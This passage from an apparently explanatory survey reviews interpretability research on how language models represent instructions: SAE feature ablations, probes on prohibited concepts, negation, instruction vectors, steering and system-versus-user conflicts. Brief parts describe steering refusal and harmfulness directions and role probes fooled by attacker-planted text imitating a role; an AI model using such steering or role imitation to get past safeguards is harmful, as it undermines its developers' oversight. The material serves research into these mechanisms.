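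An SAE can build the same large component in many ways. Suppose the component has a length of 1,000. One feature pointing in exactly that direction could produce it by activating at 1,000. Two features pointing 60 degrees to either side of that direction could also produce it if each activates at 1,000. Each contributes 500 in the right direction and 866 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. Another training run can use a different pair, with sideways parts in other directions.

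Zeroing one feature of the pair removes 500 from the component and leaves an uncancelled sideways error of 866. The resulting damage can make the feature seem essential, although much of it comes from how this particular SAE split the component. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top 50 features, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models.

Most of their SAEs limited the number of active features but not the size of the activations. The pair in the example has a total activation of 2,000, while the single feature has an activation of 1,000, so a penalty on activation size should favour the single feature. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed reconstruction error by less than 1%.

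### Correcting for the dominant direction

The main correction subtracts the dominant direction from the hidden states before training the SAE, then adds the exact original value back to the reconstruction. With this correction, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, up from 4–39.5%. If the SAE is already trained, an investigator can instead exclude from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This excluded at most 4% of the active features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred.

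The better rankings also led to features that could change a specific behaviour. Delisle and Tan used sentences where the model had to choose between "is" and "are", and picked five features from each top 50. They patched these features from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. As a control, they patched from a sentence where only a different noun had changed. They counted a success when the first patch switched the verb and the control left it unchanged.

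Excluding the aligned features from the original ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2. In Pythia-1.4B, the corrected features' success rate depended heavily on the strength of the change in activation, rising from 0% at half strength to 73% at double strength.

The correction has several limits:

- **Other features.** Across the whole SAE, only 44–68% of features recurred after the correction, about the same as before.
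- **Reconstruction.** The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. The corrected Qwen SAE still missed 22% of that variance.
- **Interpretability.** Automated descriptions of the top features predicted their activations better in five models but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.
- **Models and layers.** The top features in two Gemma 2 models already recurred 87% and 92% of the time. So did 96% of those in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where one direction held only 11% of the variance.

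The size of the original problem also depends on the type of ablation. When Delisle and Tan replaced each feature's non-zero activations in GPT-2 with other non-zero values of the same feature, 83% of the top 50 recurred without any correction, compared with 5.5% for zeroing. With the same replacement in Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred, so zeroing isn't the sole cause.

### Controls that a convincing test needs

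When removing a feature changes the output, a control of equal size shows whether the cause was that particular feature or just the large change to the hidden state. Removing a feature with an activation of 12 and a direction of length 1 changes the hidden state by a length of 12. Removing a random feature with an activation of 0.5 changes it by only 0.5, which is too small for a fair comparison. The control should be another feature that is active on the same token and whose removal changes the state by about the same length. If no other feature is active enough, the investigator can subtract a random vector of length 12.

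Liu and Deng used controls of this kind in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each feature that promoted a coherent group of tokens with one that didn't but had a similar norm and was active at the same position. Removing the first kind changed the score of the feature's main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the second. One control is rarely enough to test a single feature. Even with 19 random controls, a feature that was no different from them would have the largest effect 1 time in 20 by chance.

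The investigator should also look for the feature in at least one other SAE trained on the same layer with a different random start. If a similar direction exists there, changing it should have a similar effect. In the verb experiment, Delisle and Tan replaced their selected features with the closest matches from other training runs, and the success rates changed by no more than about half a percentage point. If there is no match, the feature may still help predict behaviour, but its effect could depend on how one SAE happened to divide the hidden state.

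Finally, researchers should test both raising and lowering the activation. If a feature on "must" helps the model reply in French, lowering it should make French replies less common, and raising it in a prompt with a weaker request should make them more common. If only raising it works, the feature can produce the behaviour, but the model may normally rely on something else. If only lowering it works, the behaviour may need other features as well, or the lower value may simply have disrupted the model. Patching allows the same check, since copying the value from the "assistant" sentence into the "professor" sentence should have the opposite effect to copying the "professor" value into the "assistant" sentence.

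## Large activations on words the model is told to avoid

Suppose a user asks a model to "describe a kitchen without mentioning knives", and a feature for knives is strongly active on the last word of the prompt. A model that will follow the instruction could have this activation, because it needs some record of which word to avoid. The same activation could occur in a model that is about to write about knives anyway, or in one that failed to process "without" and treated the sentence as a request for knives. The size of the activation doesn't distinguish these cases.

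### Probe scores under a prohibition

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a forbidden concept can still be read from a model's hidden states. Their title refers to a finding in psychology that telling people not to think about a white bear can make them think about it more. They chose 17 concepts, including knives and passwords, and wrote 136 prompts in which those concepts might come up. Each prompt had five versions:

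| Version | Text added to "Describe an arctic environment." |
|---|---|
| Absent | None |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Suppressed | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Described but not named | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Unrelated prohibition | "Do not mention flowers." |

They trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to separate text that expresses a concept from similar text that doesn't. Average accuracy on new examples was 78–83%, depending on which tokens the probes used. The table shows the average probe scores, from 0 to 1, at the layer where the suppressed and absent versions differed most.

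| Tokens used | Layer | Absent | Suppressed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's own tokens | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati describe scores as generally highest when the concept is mentioned, lower when it is suppressed, and lowest when it is absent. This holds in deeper layers. At layer 12, for example, the concept's own tokens scored 0.90, 0.83 and 0.14 respectively. But at the layers in the table, the suppressed version scored highest.

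The large reversal on the last token may come from word order. In the example prompts, the prohibition ends with the concept's name, while the request ends with "in the description", so the prohibition's last token is closer to the name. On the last token, the effect of the prohibition peaked in the first few layers and then faded. Averaged over all tokens, the effect lasted through almost the whole network, but that average includes the name itself.

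### How much comes from the words in the prompt

A probe for white bears should respond to a prompt that contains "white bear", whatever the prompt asks for. The scores at layer 0, the embedding, show how strong this effect is, because "Do not" can't yet affect the state of "bear". At that layer, the concept's own tokens scored 0.80 in both the suppressed and mentioned versions and 0.22 in the absent version. In the later layers with reported scores, the suppressed score stayed between 0.82 and 0.88.

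The version that describes the concept without naming it is a partial answer to this problem. Averaged over layers, it still scored well above the absent version in all three models tested:

| Model | Absent | Described but not named | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

So the effect doesn't require the concept's name. But "large white mammal" and "arctic regions" are closely associated with polar bears, and a probe could respond to those words alone. In Mistral-7B, the largest increase over the absent version was at layer 0, where the average of all tokens is just an average of word embeddings, so at least part of the effect comes from related vocabulary. A request using the same description, such as "Include a large white mammal living in arctic regions", would be a better comparison.

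### Attention and leakage into the replies

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that prohibiting a concept slightly reduced average attention to its tokens, from about 1.2% under a request to 1.0%, although they had expected an increase. Attention did increase in some heads, including one in layer 14 that gave these tokens 6.8 percentage points more attention under the prohibition than under the request.

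The comparison with an unrelated prohibition showed no clear difference on average. The same layer-14 head gave the concept's tokens 5.3 points more attention (p = 0.0057), but this comparison had only seven pairs of prompts. About six of the model's 1,024 heads would reach that p-value by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for this head because it also stood out in the comparison with requests.

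To look for leakage, they scored how similar each reply's meaning was to the forbidden concept. In matched pairs, a direct prohibition raised similarity by 0.012 over the absent version, about a tenth of the 0.120 that a request added. But average similarity was 0.284 under the direct prohibition and 0.299 under the unrelated one, so the small increase may come from adding any prohibition.

The choice of replies also affects these figures. The researchers excluded replies that broke the prohibition, which partly explains why their leak rate for the forbidden word is zero. The suppressed group has 375 replies instead of 408. If all 33 missing replies named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, not far below the 10% without any instruction. The group with the unrelated prohibition kept the replies that named the concept, which would have raised its average similarity.

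### Measuring on text that doesn't contain the word

A better test measures the concept on tokens unrelated to it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine of Anthropic's Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how similar the hidden states on the copied sentence were to a direction representing that word, and used their similarity to the directions for other unrelated words as a baseline.

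All nine models represented the word above baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, they all represented it less strongly, but most were still above baseline. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. It was much smaller or absent when the prompt contained a statement such as "I don't often think about aquariums" instead of an instruction, so the models' response depended on more than a "don't" near the word.

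In recent models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the concept's representation fell back to baseline by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it stayed above baseline. An investigator who checked only the final layer of Opus 4.1 would therefore miss the concept, even though it is present in the middle layers. A concept that has faded by the final layer probably has little direct influence on the next token, but it could still affect later tokens, because attention heads at later positions can use activations from the middle layers.

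*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds a baseline with no instruction. The researchers used a method that estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. Without an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared in these estimates while the model copied text. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it, but much less often than when the model was told to think about it. "Don't think about" suppressed the concept less than "ignore" did. Mentioning the concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it, so the activation that remains when a model is told to avoid a concept may come from naming the concept.

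Not every model shows this trace. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models and found that most, when told not to think about a concept, could reduce its activation to about the level seen with no instruction. Any remaining activation was strongest on punctuation and determiners.

### Rebound in the probability of the forbidden word

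Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it. They call this effect rebound. They gave nine open models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." and added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token:

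rebound = log₂ p(word after this much text) − average log₂ p(word after the longest texts)

A rebound of 1 bit means the word is twice as likely as it is after the longest texts. With negative values counted as zero, rebound in Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 2.83 bits over the range of lengths when the added text was related to the topic. At that level, the word is about seven times as likely. Rebound averaged 0.31 bits when the added text repeated what came before. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the largest models tested, showed almost no rebound with any kind of text.

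The baseline here uses the same prohibition, placed much further back in the text. A positive rebound therefore shows that the forbidden word is more likely soon after the model reads it than hundreds of tokens later. This is often true of words that nobody has forbidden. To show that the prohibition itself makes the word more likely, researchers have to compare the word's probability with and without the prohibition in the prompt. Mann and colleagues define such a measure, but their rebound curves don't use it.

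Their findings are compatible with those of Ramnauth and Scassellati, who measured hidden states and used requests and absent prompts for comparison. Suppose "knives" has a probability of 0.01% just after a prohibition, 0.0001% a thousand tokens later and 5% just after a request. The rebound is log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, but the model would still say "knives" just after the prohibition only once in 10,000 attempts, and a request would make the word 500 times as likely.

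Mann and colleagues also disabled the attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that 26.7% of heads made the forbidden word more likely, 29.7% made it less likely and the rest had little effect. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8–13 and the strongest amplifying heads around layers 12–17. A large activation on the forbidden word in the middle layers could therefore come from a component that suppresses the word or from one that amplifies it.

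### What differs when a prohibition fails

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers to 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", with and without an instruction to avoid the expected word, here "Paris". When told to avoid the word, the model still used it in 5% of answers if its probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% if that probability was at least 80%.

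Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model still gave the forbidden word when it chose the most likely token at each step. The table shows how often two possible warning signs appeared in failures and successes.

| Sign | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" | 90% | 93% |
| The prohibition raised the word's probability | 27% | 13% |

Attention to the forbidden word appeared in nine out of ten failures, but it was slightly more common when the model obeyed. Someone who examined only the failures would miss this comparison and might conclude that the attention caused them.

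The two groups differed mainly in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Among questions where the word was originally very likely, the prohibition cut its final probability from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures. Rana acknowledges that part of this gap follows from how failure is defined, because the model can only fail if the word remains likely.

Patching showed that these late layers carry the effect of the prohibition. Rana replaced the hidden state at the position where the answer begins with the state from the same question without the prohibition. In successes, patching the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38. In failures, patching layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so the prohibition had made the word more likely there. The patching sample contained extra questions where the word was originally unlikely, and prohibitions tend to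 backfire on those questions, so this result isn't typical of all failures. Patching the first 18 layers had almost no effect, since later layers could still read the instruction from other tokens.

### How models process "not"

A model could handle "an animal that is not an amphibian" in at least two ways. It could activate animals in general and then reduce the activation of amphibians, which researchers call suppression. Or it could build a representation of the whole phrase that directly favours words like "dog", which they call construction. In the kitchen example, suppression might involve a strong knife-related activation, while construction might mainly activate spoons and pans. A model could therefore process the prohibition correctly with either a high or a low knife activation.

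Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for both mechanisms in models not trained to follow instructions. They used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same text with "indeed" in place of "not". In Llama-3.1-8B, they restricted the last token to attending only to itself and the first token, in a few layers at a time. Doing this around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on the negated prompts. Replacing the attention outputs in the middle layers with those from the "indeed" prompt also made the model switch to wrong answers. Both interventions gave similar results in Mistral-7B.

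Zhou and colleagues converted these layers' attention outputs directly into scores for words to see what the layers contribute. For more than 80% of the negated prompts, at least one layer strongly favoured a word that fitted the whole phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". For more than 30%, at least one layer pushed down words related to the negated concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". The researchers conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

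The causal evidence is weaker for that last step. The interventions disrupt both mechanisms at once, so they show that attention in the middle layers matters but not how much each mechanism contributes. The 80% figure also comes from a lenient test, because the search covered the top ten words in each of nine layers, and some of those 90 words could fit by chance. For prohibitions, Mann and colleagues provide more direct causal evidence of suppression, since disabling some attention heads made the forbidden word more likely.

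Zhou and colleagues also found that models can process a negation correctly in earlier layers and still give the wrong answer. The six models they tested scored the right answer higher for 92–97% of the "indeed" prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, "not" shifted the scores in the right direction. For example, a model might score "frog" 5 points above "dog" after "indeed" and 1 point above it after "not", a shift in the right direction that is too small to change the answer.

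The researchers traced many of these errors to later attention layers, which promote words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the "not". When they blocked the last token's attention from layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other five models improved to 64–69%. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best starting layer using the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention explains only some of the errors.

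A model also has to identify which words a negation applies to. "Don't mention knives in the first paragraph" allows knives in the second. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested this in GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B. They extracted activations from prompts with ten worked examples of a task and inserted them into prompts without examples. When the task was to find the negation word, the inserted activations reproduced up to about 90% of GPT-J-6B's correct answers and 80% of Qwen3-4B's. When the task was to find the words it applied to, they reproduced between 0% and 50%. That task often required longer answers, which could partly explain the lower figures. Still, a strong activation for "not" is weak evidence that a model has identified what the negation covers.

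### The three-way comparison

To interpret a strong activation on a forbidden concept, an investigator should compare the prohibition with a matching request and with a prompt that doesn't mention the concept. "Describe a kitchen. Exclude knives." and "Describe a kitchen. Include knives." differ only in the second verb, with "knives" in the same position. The third prompt can be "Describe a kitchen. Exclude flowers.", which also contains a prohibition but doesn't mention knives.

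The investigator can then add the same opening to each reply, such as "The room is bright and", and measure the activation on those words. The measurements should cover several layers. To see whether the model obeys, the investigator also needs to let it write many complete replies to each prompt. The results might look like this:

| Prompt | Middle layer | Final layer | Replies that mention knives |
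|---|---|---|---|
| "Include knives." | 10 | 8 | 98% |
| "Exclude knives." | 6 | 1 | 2% |
| "Exclude flowers." | 1 | 1 | 15% |

The calculation for reworded prompts also gives the share of a request's effect that remains under a prohibition, with the prompt about flowers as the baseline. This share is (6 − 1) / (10 − 1), or about 56%, in the middle layer and zero in the final layer. The prohibition works in this example because it reduces the percentage of replies that mention knives from 15% to 2%. If the percentage had stayed at 15%, the prohibition would have had no effect on how often knives came up, and if it had risen to 60%, the prohibition would have backfired. The activations in the table could be the same in all three cases.

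Ramnauth and Scassellati's results show how much internal and external measures can differ. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, probe scores on the concept's own tokens were 0.87 when the prompt requested the concept, 0.85 when it prohibited the concept, and 0.26 when the concept was absent. About 96% of the increase seen with requests therefore remained under prohibition. For the similarity between the replies and the concept, only 10% remained.

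## What activations show about whether an instruction was understood

The results on prohibitions show that finding a concept inside a model isn't enough to tell whether the model understood the instruction about it. Investigators can make understanding testable by dividing it into four abilities: recognising that a passage is an instruction, representing what it asks for, identifying its source and scope, and acting on it. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might represent "reply in French" correctly but mistake it for part of a quoted email, or recognise that it came from the user and still reply in English.

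| Ability | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an instruction | A signal appears for requests in many wordings but not for "You often reply in French." | The signal follows "must" into sentences that request nothing |
| Representing the request | Copying the internal state into another prompt produces French replies there | Copying it has no effect, or produces replies about France |
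| Assigning source and scope | Replies change when the same words move from the user's message into a quoted document | Replies are the same wherever the words appear |
| Acting on it | French replies are more common with the instruction than without it | French replies are equally common without it |

A value of 12 on "must" does not by itself show whether the model understood the instruction. Every test in the table requires comparing several prompts or examining the model's replies.

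### The end of the request and the start of the reply

Chat software wraps each message in a template, which adds fixed tokens to mark where the message ends and the reply begins. These tokens come after the whole request, so attention can carry information about the request to any of them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the template. They used harmful and harmless requests, including harmful ones that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

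When the model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state at the last token of the request was closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for accepted harmless ones. At the last template token, it was closer to those for accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The earlier position therefore mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the later one reflects whether the model is about to refuse it.

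Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction for harmfulness from the earlier position and compared it with a direction for refusal. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two by refusals alone. They therefore followed each request with a question, as in "User wants to make a cake. Could this user prompt cause harm?", and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

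The harmfulness direction produced agreement here, which is good evidence that it does more than trigger refusals. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement is weaker. "No" can begin a refusal, so the direction may produce that word whatever the model has judged. In an example with a harmful request, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", which was the wrong answer.

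The choice of token affects what a measurement means. If a prompt ends with "You must reply in French.", someone who measures activations only at the last template token could mistake a decision about the reply for a representation of the request.

### Instruction vectors

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model summarises an instruction before it reads the material the instruction applies to. The study used OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. One instruction was "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color." Another was to say whether the animal could fly, so the correct answer for the same animal depended on the instruction.

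Bigoulaeva and colleagues saved the hidden state at the instruction's final punctuation mark. They then gave the model a prompt containing only a filler token and the animal's name, and replaced the filler's hidden state with the saved one at the same layer. The right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, most strongly at a few layers. Since the new prompt didn't contain the instruction, the saved state must carry information about it. They call these states instruction vectors.

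The "nonlinearity" in the title refers to the finding that, across all models and tasks, patching pairs of layers together had larger effects than the sum of their separate effects. The measure was the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. In the flying task, for example, patching layers 3 and 7 together helped much more than patching either one alone.

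For example, suppose the right answer ranks 50th without a patch, 20th with layer 3 patched and 25th with layer 7 patched. The reciprocal ranks are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04, so the separate gains are 0.03 and 0.02. If patching both layers moves the answer to second place, the gain is 0.48, almost ten times the sum of the separate gains.

Part of this could come from the measure, because reciprocal rank rises steeply near the top. But the researchers saw the same pattern in the answer's raw score. Another possible reason is that the patches affect different parts of the network. A patch at layer 7 doesn't change the layers before it. A patch at layer 3 affects some of those layers, but the patched token can't get any more information from the instruction's earlier words, because they aren't there. Patching both layers restores more of the original computation. Whatever the cause, an investigator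 who tests one layer at a time could wrongly conclude that an instruction's representation has little effect.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also wrote 200 rewordings of each instruction in the paired tasks. A linear probe identified the task from the hidden state more than 98% of the time, even in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The states are therefore stable across rewordings, but they may still depend on vocabulary. Most rewordings of the colour question probably contain "color", so a classifier that uses only the words might do nearly as well.

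To see how models use these vectors, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced the strongest attention paths from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. The paths for different instructions ran through nearly the same heads in the first layers but different heads in later layers. The researchers conclude that the vector selects which later pathway the model uses. They observed attention without changing it, so their evidence for this conclusion is less direct than patching would provide.

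The tracing also suggests that representations form as soon as a sentence is complete. The flying instruction read "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." More of the paths that favoured the right answer started at the first full stop than at the last, which is a reason to measure at the end of each sentence. All the instructions were simple and came before the query, so the results may not hold for requests mixed into other text.

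In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built similar vectors from attention heads. They summed the average outputs of the 20 heads that did most to restore the right answer when a prompt had lost its task information. Adding this sum to a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

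They then built vectors for the same tasks from worked examples, such as a list of countries and their capitals. Written instructions and examples shared only 4 of the top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. So if a component is active for worked examples but not for a written instruction, the model may still have represented the task through other heads.

### Steering towards a format

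Adding an instruction's direction to a prompt that lacks the instruction is another way to test what the direction represents. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, did this for formats such as JSON, lowercase text and replies in a particular language. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of many requests, with and without the format instruction, and averaged the differences. After scaling this average to length 1, they had a direction u. They then added c × u to the hidden state of every token at one layer, where:

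c = average of h·u with the instruction − current value of h·u

If the average with the instruction is 8 and the current value is 3, the method adds 5. If the current value is already 8, it adds nothing.

Without a written instruction, about 10% of replies met the format requirement by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, 60% to 90% of replies complied before steering, and steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models. The steering directions therefore carry usable information about the format, but much less than the written instruction does.

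Steering worked well for instructions to write in lowercase but unreliably for instructions to end with a particular sentence. The required sentence differed from prompt to prompt, so averaging probably removed it.

The tokens that a direction promotes can also show whether it represents the request or only things associated with it. The German direction promoted common German words such as "die" and "im". The Urdu direction's top tokens were "Islam", "Pakistan" and "Pak", which suggest topics more than a choice of language. Directions for avoiding a word made that word more likely. So a direction derived from prompts that contain an instruction can mostly encode the instruction's subject.

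### A direction that predicts compliance

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that the model would comply with an instruction. They used five types of instruction, such as including certain keywords, avoiding them, or ending with a given sentence. They paired each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, and checked the replies with simple programs.

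They trained linear probes to predict whether each reply would follow the instruction. They use "first token" to mean the model's state after it has read the whole prompt and before it has written anything. The table shows the probes' AUC (0.5 is chance) at that point in a fairly early layer, and the effect of steering along the probe's direction in the last layer.

| Model | AUC, new tasks | AUC, new instruction types | Compliance, unsteered | Compliance, steered | Compliance, random direction |
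|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 57% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 61% | 65% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 71% | 74% | 63% |

The probes worked on tasks they hadn't seen, but their accuracy was close to chance on new types of instruction. Training on a wider set of 25 instruction types gave similar results. So the experiment found no general signal that a reply would follow its instructions.

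The probes may also have succeeded on new tasks by recognising the type of instruction and predicting that type's usual compliance rate. They could do this if each probe covered all five types at once, as the description suggests. Some instructions are easier than others, and Phi-3 complied every time when asked to use a keyword a set number of times. If a model complied with one type 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, and both were equally common, a classifier that uses only the type would have an AUC of 0.81. It would have no basis for predicting compliance with a type absent from its training data. Training and testing a probe within a single type would rule out this explanation.

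Steering along the probe's direction raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points. The gap between the probe's direction and a random one was larger, at 4 to 11 points, but only because random directions reduced compliance. The researchers also tested the steering probe on the same prompts they trained it on, and the results were slightly worse when they held some prompts back. The direction seems to affect behaviour, but only modestly.

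To find out what the compliance direction represents, Heo and colleagues took 20 prompts about avoiding keywords and switched to a more familiar task, made the instruction easier, or reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. In the two Llama 2 models, the change in the hidden state aligned most closely with the compliance direction when the prompt was reworded. They conclude that the direction is tied more to phrasing than to difficulty, which could explain why small changes in wording affect compliance.

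That conclusion rests on very few prompts and one type of instruction. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, so they may share a style, and the alignment test didn't measure whether the rewordings changed the replies. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the probe's score as a measure of comprehension, since two prompts that ask for the same thing can have different scores.

### Predicting a correct answer from the prompt

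In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes to predict whether models would solve maths and coding problems. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The researchers also trained one classifier on the words in each problem and another on its length. This table gives the AUC for some of their tests.

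| Model and task | What counts as success | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | A single answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | A single answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, coding | Any of five attempts | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, low reasoning effort | Majority of five answers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, high reasoning effort | Majority of five answers | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

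The probe usually did better than both baselines, but length alone beat it in the second row and words alone beat it in the third. Without the word baseline, an AUC of 0.81 would look like good evidence of an internal signal.

The signal also weakened as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. From low to high effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, which means that much of the information was still present but a linear probe couldn't extract it. Longer reasoning probably also makes the outcome depend more on what the model writes after the prompt.

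A probe that predicts a model's success may partly be measuring the problem's difficulty. On a set of competition problems, probes predicted how difficult students had found each question (rank correlations of 0.83–0.87) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40–0.64).

A model can understand a request and still answer it wrongly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore counted separately whether an answer was of the right kind. When asked for the colour of a flamingo, a model that answers "green" has followed the instruction but got the fact wrong, while a model that answers "yes" hasn't followed the instruction.

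### Conflicting instructions from different sources

When the system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain English, developers usually want the model to follow the system prompt. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 such conflicts and used programs to check which requirement each reply met. Without a conflict, all eight models met the requirements more than 94% of the time. Under conflict, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged across models from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

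In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which side of a conflict between instructions would win with 97% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues expected a high figure, because a model that produces both outcomes must differ internally between them. For comparison, they trained another classifier on a description of the prompt, which covered which conflict it was, which side had which requirement, and how each side phrased its request. That classifier reached 80%, so the activations add 17 points to what the description alone can predict.

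Even that conclusion may be too strong. If a model always prefers prose to JSON and bullets to numbered lists, it will follow the system prompt whenever the prompt asks for the preferred format. Predicting this depends on the combination of which formats conflict and which one the system prompt asks for. The baseline gave each factor a separate weight and added them up, so it could miss such patterns.

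It is also unclear what the probe detects. It was most accurate at layer 26 of 32, where the hidden state may already contain the first word of the reply, such as "Greetings" when the user has asked for that opening. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy peaked at 95% on the last token of the finished reply, after the model had already written its choice. The probes show that the outcome can be read from the activations, but not that the model represents the system prompt as having more authority.

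As in the Heo experiment, the signal transferred poorly. Probes trained on one category of requirement and tested on another averaged 50% in Qwen2.5-7B and 56% in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 68% and 65% when trained and tested on the same category.

The steering results are stronger evidence that something inside the model affects whether it follows the system prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on each of four of the conflicts and averaged the probes' directions. Adding the average at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%, so a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its direction steered the model.

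The 53.0% may be slightly too high. In one example, the system prompt specified the present tense and the steered reply used the future. The checking program counted the reply as a success because it mainly checked for past-tense verbs and found few. Steering had almost no effect on two of the eight combinations of conflict and side.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both requirements into a single user message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 29 percentage points less often than it followed the first requirement in that message. The researchers call models with this pattern "anti-hierarchy". But the two setups differ both in the requirement's role and in whether the two requirements share a message.

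In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these factors in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first won 72–95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the first won 23–63% of the time, although neither line was in the system prompt. Some of Llama's 29-point gap could therefore come from putting the lines in separate messages, though Laddha and colleagues didn't test Llama.

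They also kept an instruction's text and position the same and changed only whether it was in the system prompt or in a labeled user message. (For gpt-oss, they used a developer message instead of the system prompt.) In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, every model followed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, by 6 to 49 percentage points. So the role itself affects whether models follow an instruction, and in these tasks the effect was the opposite of what developers want.

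An activation that is higher on a system instruction than on a user instruction could likewise reflect the instruction's position, label or role. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes a probe that avoids part of this problem. It is trained on the same web documents placed in different roles, so it can't use topic to tell the roles apart. But a strong role signal can still be wrong about the text's source. Laddha and colleagues cite work in which such probes classified text planted by an attacker according to the role it imitated.

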